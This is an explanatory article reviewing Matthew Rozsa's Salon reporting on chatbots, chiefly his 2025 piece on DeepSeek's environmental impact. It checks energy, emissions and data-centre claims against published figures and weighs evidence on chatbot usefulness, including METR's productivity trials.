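# Matthew Rozsa's Salon reporting on ChatGPT and other chatbots

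## Who Matthew Rozsa is and how Salon covered chatbots

Matthew Rozsa is a journalist who was a staff writer at Salon, an American online magazine of news and opinion, from 2016 through 2025. He wrote mostly about science, and in his later years there mostly about climate change. He only occasionally wrote about chatbots such as ChatGPT. In January 2025 he examined whether the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was less harmful to the environment than its American rivals. In April 2023 he wrote about deepfakes, videos or recordings in which AI makes people appear to do or say things they didn't.

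Rozsa trained in history. He earned a bachelor's degree at Bard College in 2006 and a master's at Rutgers-Newark in 2012, according to Salon's biography, and then left a doctoral programme at Lehigh University after his adviser died, with only the dissertation left to finish. His master's thesis was about Grover Cleveland's 1887 State of the Union message, according to his page at the magazine Reason. Before Salon he freelanced for outlets including The Daily Dot and Quartz and had a column at Mic, and for years he wrote about politics and culture as much as science.

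His turn to climate reporting included some formal training. In 2022 he won a fellowship from the Metcalf Institute, a centre at the University of Rhode Island that teaches journalists about environmental science. The theme that year was flooding, and the *2022 Annual Science Immersion Workshop for Journalists* covered how climate change affects the frequency and intensity of floods and how communities adapt. Nothing in these biographies suggests a background in computing. Rozsa covered chatbots as a general science reporter, by interviewing people who know the subject.

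Rozsa rarely wrote about chatbots. QOSHE, a website that collects columnists' work, lists fifty pieces by him between 22 November 2024 and the end of January 2025. One, another piece on Grover Cleveland, ran in Reason. The other 49 ran in Salon, and only the DeepSeek article concerns chatbots. Going by headlines and opening lines, about fifteen of the Salon pieces deal with climate change or the politics around it, and thirteen with space. The rest cover subjects such as contagious urination in chimpanzees, a pig-organ transplant and the chemicals in smartwatch bands. The closest to a second AI story is a December piece about scientists who want to upload the brain.

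The count covers ten weeks out of roughly nine years, and an aggregator can miss articles, but Salon's own archive gives a similar result. One page of Salon's articles on artificial intelligence, running up to the end of April 2023, has 23 entries, and only the deepfake article has Rozsa's byline. Another page, filed under "AI", goes further back and adds one older piece of his, on Donald Trump and artificial intelligence.

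### How a chatbot produces an answer

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage, which lets it write and answer questions. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or DeepSeek's app, is a product built around a model that lets users type messages to it. Writers, including Salon's, often don't distinguish between the two. In the essays below, "GPT-3" (a model) and "ChatGPT" (a chatbot) mean more or less the same thing.

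The model takes the text so far, including the user's question, and gives a probability to every word or fragment of a word that might come next. After "the capital of France is", nearly all of the probability goes to "Paris". The program picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process, several hundred times for a page of prose.

The probabilities depend on numbers inside the model, often billions of them, which are set during training. The computer runs the model on a passage, compares its prediction with the word that actually came next, and adjusts the numbers so that the right word would have been a little more likely. It repeats this over more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People usually tune the model afterwards so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them. Training a leading model takes thousands to tens of thousands of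 GPUs, the chips that do this arithmetic, and can last as long as a year, according to the University of Illinois' *Why DeepSeek could be good news for energy consumption*.

All of that happens before the public sees the product. Inference is the computation the finished model does each time it answers, with its numbers now fixed. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training does, but the total grows with every question, so a popular model can use a great deal of electricity even if training it took little.

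The basic loop does not look up facts. This does less harm on well-covered subjects, where the most likely next word is often also the true one. On thinly covered subjects, the model still produces text, and a false sentence can be just as probable as a true one. The result is a fabrication, commonly called a hallucination, in which the chatbot presents a false statement as fact.

In Salon's *AI chatbots learned to write before they could learn to think* (2023), Jeffrey Lee Funk and Gary N. Smith describe asking GPT-3 for an article on the benefits of eating a pound of M&Ms a day. The model produced one, and they asked for references. It supplied several, with authors, years, journals, volumes and page numbers. Funk and Smith spent some time searching for them and concluded that all were fictitious. When they told the model this, it replied that the references were real and reliable.

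Scholarly references follow a rigid pattern and appear often in the training text, so a model can produce a surname, a plausible journal and a page range for an article that doesn't exist. The reassurance that followed was generated the same way, as a likely continuation of the text.

Developers have since given many chatbots the ability to search the web and use the pages they find, and have added filters that catch some errors before users see them. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a paper in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, says such measures can improve accuracy. Fabrications persist, however, because the underlying model still predicts the next word.

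### What Salon published as ChatGPT spread

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had a million users within five days and a hundred million monthly users within two months, as Halpern recounted in *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (2023). In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) examined company websites, interviews with Silicon Valley figures and New York Times articles, and found that prominent promoters and a media frenzy together drove the hype.

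Salon's best-known commentary took the opposite view, and Smith and Funk wrote much of it. Smith is an economist at Pomona College who writes about the misuse of data. Funk is a retired professor who studies hype around start-ups. Smith wrote eight of the 23 entries on Salon's archive page, six of them with Funk.

Smith opened the year alone, on 1 January 2023, with an essay on the delusions that a writing machine encourages. Mind Matters (2023), a news site on natural and artificial intelligence, reproduced one of its examples. Smith told GPT-3 that he had 47 pennies, threw away 44 and split the remainder into three groups. How many in each? The model's answer was three. Asked whether it was sure, it produced an explanation in which 44 divided by 3 came to 14.4. (The right answer is one penny.)

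The M&M essay followed on 22 January. Funk and Smith argued that language models write without thinking because they do not know what words mean. They were partly replying to Erwin Mayer, an investor who had proposed that a chatbot could check itself by naming sources for each claim, running the searches, comparing the results with what it wrote, and rewriting wherever they disagreed. Funk and Smith called linking the models to the internet a dead end, since the models had already trained on it. That was a poor argument, because training retains only imprecise statistical information about a page, whereas a search gives the model the page's text while it is answering, and this is the technique that now improves accuracy. Their doubt that search would fully solve the problem has held up better.

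In *AI chatbots are having their "tulip mania" moment*, published in Salon on 21 February 2023, Funk and Smith compared investors' enthusiasm to the Dutch craze for tulip bulbs in the seventeenth century. Google had just shown off its own chatbot, which got a fact about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value. Funk and Smith thought investors had misread the event, since Google's model had the same flaw as OpenAI's and was no worse. They also criticized the technology's electricity use and carbon emissions, two years before Rozsa took up that question. Futurism, a technology news site, reported on the essay as a prediction that the industry was a bubble doomed to burst.

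A month later, Funk and Smith criticized Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had forecast that thinking programs would soon read legal documents and give medical advice. Salon's *Don't believe the hype* (2023), which appears to be the piece the archive lists as "The ChatGPT grift", cited a report in which tax experts checked ChatGPT's answers to questions on a support forum. The answers all sounded plausible but were all wrong. Funk and Smith wrote that such models could at best produce rough drafts of low-value text for people to check.

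Smith's Salon essay of 30 April 2023, *ChatGPT and its ilk are still "fake" intelligence*, has the most instructive of the tests. A box holds three cards: one red on both sides, one blue on both sides, and one red on one side and green on the other. Someone draws a card at random, looks at one side at random and sees red. The problem is to find the probability that the other side is green. The answer is 1/3, because the three red faces are equally likely to be showing and only one has green behind it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same result. The probability of seeing a red side with green behind it is 1/6, the probability of seeing a red side is 1/2, and 1/6 divided by 1/2 is 1/3.

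ChatGPT also used Bayes' theorem, in an answer so long that Smith split it into nine parts to go through it. The chatbot set the probability of a red front, given a green back, at zero. The correct value is one, because the only card with a green side is red on the other. This error made its final result zero, which its closing remarks then contradicted.

Examples like these are good evidence that the chatbots of early 2023 were unreliable and that a confident tone did not mean an answer was right. They are weaker evidence for the larger thesis. Smith and Funk picked the failures themselves, so the essays don't show how often the models went wrong. Their claim in the tulip essay that more training text would not fix such failures was also a forecast about models that did not yet exist.

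Other contributors had narrower concerns. In Salon's *Who's afraid of ChatGPT?* (2023), Nolan Higdon and Allison Butler, who teach media literacy, told fellow teachers not to panic about cheating, which is much older than ChatGPT and which students often turn to when they are short of time or desperate for grades. They wanted teachers to bring the chatbot into class, examine its biases with students, and have them outline or present their work in person.

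Alison Stine complained about people using AI to pitch stories. Her piece appears in the archive between the tulip essay and Higdon and Butler's, so it dates from late February or early March. Editors had reason to be irritable then because the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld had stopped taking submissions after receiving a flood of machine-written stories, as Prakash reported in *‘Out-of-hand’ flood of ChatGPT-like A.I.-generated stories* (2023).

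### Telling Rozsa's claims from his sources' claims

Rozsa wrote none of these pieces. Smith and Funk argue for their own views in their essays, whereas Rozsa's chatbot articles report what experts think. He asks several experts a question, quotes or paraphrases their answers, and connects them with sentences of his own. A reader who wants to know what Rozsa thinks has to separate those sentences from the experts' answers.

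For Salon's *Is DeepSeek really better for the environment than ChatGPT and Gemini?* (2025), David Rolnick, a computer scientist at McGill University, told Rozsa that almost no information was available about either ChatGPT or DeepSeek. If that is mistaken, the mistake is Rolnick's, and Rozsa is responsible only for quoting him correctly and for thinking him worth quoting. Reporters often quote people they disagree with, so the quotation doesn't show that Rozsa agrees with Rolnick.

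Rozsa also gives his own opinions in sentences he doesn't attribute to anyone. When he writes that climate scientists are "rightfully worried" about the energy that data centers use, he reports their worry and agrees with it.

His choice of sources is also evidence, though weaker. The article quotes two academics, Rolnick and one other, along with an executive at a chip company and an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. It quotes the analyst last, and it quotes no one from DeepSeek, OpenAI or Google. Rozsa did not interview everyone he quotes. He or the magazine reached Rolnick and the analyst, whose quotes are marked "told Salon", but the executive's view comes from the Associated Press and the other academic's from a prepared statement.

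Some sentences could express either Rozsa's view or a source's. Right after quoting the analyst, Rozsa writes that policymakers and investors should acknowledge that AI can develop without a catastrophic carbon footprint. He may be paraphrasing her or drawing his own conclusion. It is fair to attribute an unattributed sentence to Rozsa, since he chose to vouch for it, while remembering that the idea may have come from a source.

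Headlines deserve the least weight because editors write them at most publications. "The ChatGPT grift" may be the archive's title for Smith and Funk's March essay, but the essay itself never uses the word "grift".

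## Was DeepSeek better for the environment than ChatGPT?

Rozsa wrote about DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, just after the Chinese company's new chatbot had astonished the technology industry by seeming to match ChatGPT and Gemini at a fraction of the cost. Critics had long complained that AI strains electrical grids, so Rozsa called a cheaper chatbot "presumably good news for the environment" and then reported experts' views on the idea.

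David Rolnick, the most sceptical, told Salon that any figures for either chatbot's environmental impact were speculation, that a massive difference between them was unlikely, and that how much people used them mattered most. Rahul Sandhil, a marketing executive at the chip company MediaTek, was more hopeful. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware. Rozsa wrote that this might move some routine queries from data centres to phones. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds noted that the models handled only language, which Rozsa thought might explain their smaller footprint. Julie McNamara of the Union of Concerned Scientists wanted regulators to question the forecasts behind new fossil-fuel plants before those plants locked in decades of emissions.

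### What DeepSeek's training figures show

Rolnick was too pessimistic about training. A month before the article, DeepSeek (2024) had published a technical report on V3, the language model behind its chatbot. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips and finished the main stage in under two months. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that performed about as well or slightly worse, needed 11 times as many GPU-hours (30.84 million) on better chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

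Most of the gap comes from V3's design. V3 contains 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). A small routing component picks which groups of parameters, called experts, will handle each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. The arithmetic per token grows roughly in line with the number of parameters used, so Llama does about 11 times as much. Because the two companies trained on similar amounts of text, the ratio for training as a whole is similar. It matches the ratio of GPU-hours partly by luck, since the chips differed and DeepSeek also saved time by storing many numbers less precisely.

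DeepSeek's well-known cost figure of $5.576 million is less reliable. The company multiplied its GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour and left out earlier research and trial runs. An expert at the University of Illinois likewise said that a sum under $6 million was plausible because it covered only the training of a single model and none of the groundwork.

These figures compare DeepSeek with Llama, not with ChatGPT or Gemini, the two chatbots in Rozsa's headline. OpenAI and Google had published no GPU-hour counts for their leading models. E&E News' *Game changer* reported DeepSeek's claim that its model used roughly 10 to 40 times less energy than similar American technology. The GPU-hours lend support to the low end of that range, but only for training and only against one American model.

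Cohn's remark about language doesn't explain the gap either, because Llama 3.1 405B was also a text-only model. The remark was true of V3 but not of every model DeepSeek had released. Three days before the article appeared, the company released Janus-Pro, a much smaller model that both interprets and generates images.

The 11-fold ratio is even less informative about the energy spent on answering questions (inference). *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks* (2026) cites figures showing that about three fifths of Google's energy for machine learning went to inference. Tech Brew's *DeepSeek AI uses fewer chips, making it more sustainable, study finds* reported a comparison of the same GPU-hours by Greenly, a French sustainability software company, and described training as usually the most carbon-intensive step, which may hold for a model few people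 use.

By a rough calculation, answering messages at ChatGPT's scale would use as much electricity in about twelve weeks as DeepSeek saved in training. If each chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws one kilowatt, DeepSeek's training used about 28 million kilowatt-hours less than Meta's. ChatGPT was handling a billion messages a day in December 2024, and OpenAI later put the average at 0.34 watt-hours (Wh) per message, which comes to 340,000 kilowatt-hours a day.

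V3's design reduces the computation needed for each token, so DeepSeek's answers may well use little energy per word. But the model that made the company famous that January was R1, a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. A model that does this can use more energy per answer even if it is efficient per token. In the experiments in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), turning on extended thinking made models produce 21 to 75% more tokens per problem but changed the energy per token by less than 1%.

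### Could the models run on phones?

V3, the DeepSeek model people were talking about, is too large to run on a phone. Stored at one byte per parameter, it takes up 671 gigabytes, and a good phone has perhaps 16 gigabytes of memory. Routing each token to only some of the model's experts doesn't reduce the memory needed, because successive tokens use different experts and all of them have to be available.

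Later open-weight models are no easier to host. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled four large systems, including a newer DeepSeek model, from published designs. The smallest workable installations needed between 8 and 32 data-centre GPUs, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, so few people can run such models even though anyone may download them.

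Phones can run much smaller models, which use very little energy for routine questions. The lowest estimate for a short answer in *TokWatt*, a database of published figures on AI's energy use (Bahi, 2026), is 0.03 Wh, for a model with eight billion parameters. That saving comes from the model's size, not from moving it out of the data centre. A data centre processes many people's requests together, which spreads the work of reading the model's parameters from memory. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, energy efficiency improved 3.2-fold as the load rose from 1 to 16 requests a second. A phone serves one person, so it gets little of this benefit.

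Rozsa properly hedged the idea ("assuming one has the sufficient hardware"). *What does DeepSeek mean for AI's environmental impact?* (Collins, 2025), published by the German broadcaster DW on the same day, also suggested that some queries might run on smartphones. Rozsa could have told readers that MediaTek sells phone chips, which gave Sandhil a commercial reason to like the idea.

### How much energy an answer takes

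On inference, Rolnick's complaint about missing data was fair. The usual figure at the time was about 3 Wh per ChatGPT question. Alex de Vries estimated it in a 2023 commentary, using chip specifications and assumptions about model size and the length of a typical exchange. Collins repeated a version of it when she wrote that a question to ChatGPT used nearly ten times the electricity of a Google search, which Google had put at 0.3 Wh in 2009.

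That summer, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) published better figures in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They metered the machines that serve Gemini and found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh, ordinary processors and memory for 0.06, idle machines kept ready for busy periods for 0.02, and cooling and other overheads for 0.02. Counting only the chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 Wh, and such differences in what is counted are one reason published estimates disagree so much. The 0.24 Wh figure excludes training and the user's own device.

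These are a company's figures for its own product, but other estimates are similar. OpenAI reported 0.34 Wh without explaining how it got the figure. A Microsoft study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimated a median of 0.31 Wh for large, well-run systems. Bahi found that five independent estimates for ordinary production chatbots agreed within a factor of 1.8.

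Elsworth and colleagues also reported that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies it was about 8 Wh in May 2024. So 3 Wh was not an absurd guess at the time, even though it is about ten times too high for a short answer now.

Among the sources Bahi reviewed, only Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral had published their own per-query figures, and Mistral's covered emissions and water. DeepSeek had published none. Almost two years after Rozsa's article, nobody can compare measurements of a DeepSeek answer and a Gemini answer, and Rolnick is still right on that point.

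Even if the two chatbots used the same amount of energy, one could be worse for the climate, because emissions depend on how the electricity is generated. Google estimates that one prompt produces 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, including 0.02 grams from electricity, but it takes credit for clean electricity it buys elsewhere. At the average emissions of the grids where its data centres sit, the electricity alone would account for about 0.08 grams.

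The larger change since January 2025 is in what people ask AI to do. Bahi's reference value for an answer from a reasoning model is 4.7 Wh (range 1.1 to 34), about 14 times that of a short chat answer. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) quotes a figure near the top of that range, 33.8 Wh for a long prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks*, the models that scored above 80% on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, used between 1.5 and 50 Wh of GPU energy per correct answer.

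Agents use far more energy. An agent is a model that works through a job in many steps, using other software and rereading its growing record of the work each time. Bahi estimates that one task delegated to a coding agent uses 150 Wh, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. This is among the weakest numbers in the database because it rests on one analyst's records of his own use and on a guess about the energy needed to reread stored text, which no provider discloses.

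### From one user to a billion

Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day asks 7,300 a year. At 0.24 Wh each, those questions use about 1.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh), compared with 21.9 kWh at the older figure of 3 Wh.

For a billion such people, the figures would be 1.75 and 21.9 terawatt-hours (TWh), because one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours. For comparison, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that all the world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025.

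| Daily use per person | kWh a year, one person | TWh a year, a billion people | Compared with all data centres in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 short questions at 0.24 Wh | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.4% |
| 20 short questions at 3 Wh | 21.9 | 21.9 | 4.5% |
| 20 reasoning answers at 4.7 Wh | 34.3 | 34.3 | 7.1% |
| 20 short questions at 0.24 Wh and 1 agent task | 56.5 | 56.5 | 11.6% |
| 20 short questions at 0.24 Wh and 10 agent tasks | 549 | 549 | 113% |

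The first row underestimates real use. Google's 0.24 Wh is a median, so a few very heavy requests barely affect it, but they can add a lot to the total. In Garland and Heneghan's model of Australian universities, the most demanding 10% of requests used about 60% of the energy. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of visible prompts gave a total 3.4 times too low, partly because of these heavy requests and partly because one prompt can trigger further model calls that the user never sees. If the same correction applied to the billion people in the first row, they would use about 6 TWh, still only a little over 1% of the total.

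Short questions therefore use little energy, and the writer Andy Masley is right to tell individuals not to worry about them. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), he compared a prompt to a few seconds of microwave use and estimated that it would take 200 to 1,000 prompts to raise a person's footprint by 1%. But one agent task uses as much energy as about 600 median Gemini prompts, so his advice doesn't cover someone who delegates several a day.

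Rolnick's point about use still holds, though the kind of use matters more than the number of questions. For short questions, the choice between chatbots probably makes a difference of only a fraction of a watt-hour, while a single job given to an agent can use more energy than a month of those questions. But he went too far in saying that differences between models would "pale" beside the decision whether to use AI at all. On the mathematics problems, moving from the least to the most efficient combination of model and hardware would save 97% of the energy per correct answer, nearly as much as not asking the question at all.

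Rozsa wrote that DeepSeek wouldn't help the environment unless people adopted it, which assumes that they would use it in place of something worse. He missed the possibility, raised by Collins and Greenly, that a more efficient technology gets cheaper, people use more of it, and the extra use cancels the saving. This is known as the Jevons paradox. Later figures fit the warning. The IEA reports that energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Efficient models alone haven't brought the total down, though the figures don't prove that efficiency caused the growth, since new users and new abilities would have increased demand anyway.

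### Data-centre demand and new power plants

Rozsa's forecast for the United States has held up. He wrote that the energy drain from data centres was expected to double or triple by 2028, which matches the wording of the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2024). The underlying figures, from Berkeley Lab (2025), were 176 TWh in 2023 and a projected 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) now expect 464 TWh in 2028, about 2.6 times the 2023 figure, in the laboratory's updated report, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. All of these totals include data centres not used for AI.

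His statement that Google and Meta "have reopened coal plants" is wrong. He gave no example, but the closest case is in The Washington Post's *A Utility Promised To Stop Burning Coal* (2024). The Omaha Public Power District, a public utility in Nebraska, had promised to stop burning coal at two units of its North Omaha plant by 2023, then postponed this to 2026. Google and Meta didn't own the plant, and the units had never closed.

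The two companies' data centres were still a large part of the reason. By the utility's own estimate, data centres accounted for two thirds of the expected growth in local demand, and Meta's alone used nearly as much energy in 2023 as the two coal units produced. OPPD instead blamed slow wind and solar projects and regulatory delays. In December 2025 its board voted 6–2 to keep burning coal and delay the switch to gas again, until at least 2028, according to 3 News Now's *North Omaha power station will continue burning coal as board delays transition*. OPPD confirms that units 4 and 5 remain on coal. Rozsa could accurately have written that data centres were keeping old coal units open.

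McNamara's warning about gas has gained more importance than any other part of the article. She hoped DeepSeek would give regulators the confidence to challenge forecasts of ever-rising demand. Worldwide data-centre electricity consumption grew by 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's projections, but forecasts for later years differ widely. Smith and colleagues expect American data centres to use 649 TWh in 2030, while the IEA, using a broadly similar method in early 2025, expected about 430 TWh.

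A gap that wide matters when planning a power station. Smith and colleagues assume that an AI chip stays in service for about five years, whereas McNamara worried about gas infrastructure that would last for decades. If the demand fails to appear, somebody still has to pay for the plant. An analyst made a similar point in Inside Climate News' *DeepSeek's Emergence Shows the Power Sector's AI Dreams May Not Proceed*, advising electricity suppliers to get assurances in case a data centre's backers cancel it.

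Developers have still gone ahead with gas. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas generation could be running on data-centre sites by 2030, mostly in the United States. But satellite images showed land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the American projects, so regulators have some time to ask the questions McNamara wanted them to.

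## Are chatbots useful enough to justify the excitement?

Rozsa's DeepSeek article also argues that if most chatbot use has no real benefit, people would do better to use chatbots less than to look for a cleaner one. Rolnick told Salon that society hadn't "yet worked out" whether large generative models were useful in most of the cases where people used them, and it was unclear to him whether most uses of ChatGPT and DeepSeek were beneficial.

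Rozsa's own advice is that policymakers and investors should ask which AI programs are "truly necessary". He wrote that limiting AI to "necessary and irreplaceable" uses could at least somewhat reduce the harm. He added that people can often do a Google search or ask a human to do what AI executives want AI to do.

Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Every use of a large chatbot does some environmental harm.
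2. Most uses bring no clear benefit (Rolnick).
3. A web search or another person could often do the same job (Rozsa).
4. People should therefore keep AI for jobs that nothing else can do, which would reduce the harm and cost them little (Rozsa).

Though neither man says so, the argument depends on people losing little by cutting back, because giving up something valuable to save a tiny amount of electricity would not be worthwhile. Rolnick said the benefits were unclear, which was fair in January 2025, when there were few good measurements. That uncertainty is a reason to measure the benefits, but it justifies cutting back only if each use does considerable harm.

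Rozsa makes the argument slightly unclear by saying that limiting AI would help if many routine AI functions can run "without massive data centers". If he means that small models on phones could handle them, there is less reason to ration AI, since those models use little energy. The argument works better if he means doing without AI altogether, which fits his remark about Google searches.

### Stock prices and OpenAI's losses

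Rozsa's wording shows that he thought the excitement went beyond the evidence. He refers to the "AI craze" and complains that people have often "hand-waved away" AI's demands for money and electricity as a trade-off for the bright future it will allegedly bring. As support, he mentions that DeepSeek had wiped at least $1.2 trillion off the stock market and that companies like OpenAI had operated for a decade without making a profit. Unlike Smith and Funk, he doesn't support his view with examples of chatbots failing.

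Neither fact is much evidence about whether chatbots are useful. Share prices fell because investors thought a good chatbot might need fewer expensive chips. That hurt chip companies' shareholders, but cheaper chatbots benefit the people who use them. A company can also lose money on a product its customers value, by charging too little for it or by spending heavily on the next version. "A decade" is a little unfair to OpenAI, which began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and had been selling access to ChatGPT for only about two years.

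The losses are better evidence about the investors' excitement, because investors were betting on profits that had yet to appear.

### What counts as necessary

Strictly speaking, AI is necessary only when nothing else could do the job. Hardly any uses meet that standard, since people wrote letters, fixed software and planned holidays before ChatGPT existed. A rule against unnecessary uses of technology would also forbid dishwashers and most Google searches, because people can wash dishes by hand and look things up in libraries.

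A more sensible rule is that a use is worthwhile if it beats the best alternative after counting the user's time, the energy and the risk of a wrong answer. The alternatives also take time and energy and can give wrong answers. Google's old figure for a search, 0.3 Wh, is slightly higher than its 2025 figure for a median Gemini prompt, so switching from one to the other would not obviously save energy. Since 2024 Google has also placed AI-written summaries above many of its search results, so a search may run a language model anyway.

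A laptop that draws 30 watts uses 5 Wh of electricity in ten minutes, about as much as 20 median Gemini prompts. So if a chatbot answers correctly and spares someone ten minutes of clicking through websites, it probably saves energy overall. Asking a colleague takes up two people's time, though the colleague may also notice that the question was the wrong one.

Rozsa wanted policymakers and investors to ask what is necessary, and Rolnick left the decision to society. But none of these groups can judge whether an individual question to a chatbot is worthwhile. The same request to summarise a contract may be idle curiosity for one person and keep another from signing something ruinous. The user knows what the answer is worth but doesn't pay for the emissions.

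Economists usually suggest charging for the emissions and letting users decide whether the chatbot is worth it. For short questions the charge would be tiny. The electricity for a median Gemini prompt produces about 0.08 grams of carbon dioxide at average grid emissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a tonne does about $190 of damage, so the prompt does less than two thousandths of a cent. A coding agent's task, at 150 Wh, would come to about one cent. These figures leave out water and chip manufacturing, but those costs would have to be thousands of times larger to outweigh a few minutes of anyone's time.

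The case for rationing therefore needs a stronger premise than the one Rolnick gave. Most uses would have to be worthless or do harm in some other way, such as by misleading people.

### What people use ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, gives the best account of those uses. OpenAI's economists wrote it with the Harvard economist David Deming. They used software to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic, so nobody had to read people's messages. The paper covers ChatGPT's use from its launch to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the analysis drew on 1.5 million conversations, at a time when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users.

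Most of this use is unrelated to paid work, and the share of such messages grew from 53% to more than 70%. Nearly 80% of conversations were for practical guidance, seeking information or writing.

Rozsa's advice suits some of these uses better than others. A Google search is an obvious substitute for a chatbot when someone is seeking information, which accounted for about a quarter of messages by mid-2025. It is a partial substitute for practical guidance, because a website can explain how to descale a kettle but can't answer a follow-up question about the reader's own kettle. A search can't rewrite a clumsy email, though a friend with free time could.

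The study can't show whether the answers helped people. ChatGPT's popularity can't show this either, though OpenAI presents it as support for the belief that access to AI should be a basic right. Hundreds of millions of users presumably think ChatGPT helps them, but they could be wrong. Finding out requires comparing the same kind of work done with and without AI.

### Whether AI saves programmers time

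METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a group that tests what AI systems can do, began such a comparison within weeks of Rozsa's article. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Each programmer listed work that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude models.

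The programmers completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and AI can raise those counts just by writing longer code or splitting up the work. Here the programmers defined each job before the coin flip, and METR measured the time it took:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

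A negative S means AI saved time. S was +19%, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from +2% to +39%. A job that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 with it. The programmers had predicted AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

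This is good evidence for Rolnick's doubts about the AI of early 2025. Skilled programmers working on code they knew well felt that AI was helping while it slowed them down, so ChatGPT's popularity can't prove that it is useful. But the finding doesn't extend to everyone, because these programmers needed little help with their own projects, which had exacting standards. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers building a basic web server finished 56% faster with AI. That is a much easier task for a language model, since its training text probably contained many similar programs.

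METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI cut the time taken by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial (interval for the change in time, −38% to +9%). For the 47 newcomers, the estimated cut was 4% (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

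The larger problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged them. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some jobs to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Leaving out the jobs where AI helps most makes it look less useful than it is, and Becker and colleagues think the true saving was probably larger than they estimated. The refusals alone don't prove this, since the programmers in the first trial had also been sure that AI was helping.

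AI can also save time on work that isn't very valuable. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but it isn't important to the project, and the researcher might never have built it without AI.

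That dashboard is the sort of unnecessary use Rozsa had in mind. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study that found a similar gap among software developers, who can write much more code with AI but don't release as much new software.

Even the lower figures in the survey may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more of the questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

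AI is also improving too fast for any of these numbers to last. In a small pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it can't show how much either model helped, but it does show that a trial of one year's models can be a poor guide to the next year's.

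Long technical jobs, such as speeding up a script, are awkward for Rozsa's argument that AI should be kept for irreplaceable uses. They are among the uses his rule would most readily allow, because a web search can't do them, but they also use the most energy when people hand them to agents. The rule would eliminate many quick questions, which use very little energy, and leave the heaviest use alone.

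### Wrong answers

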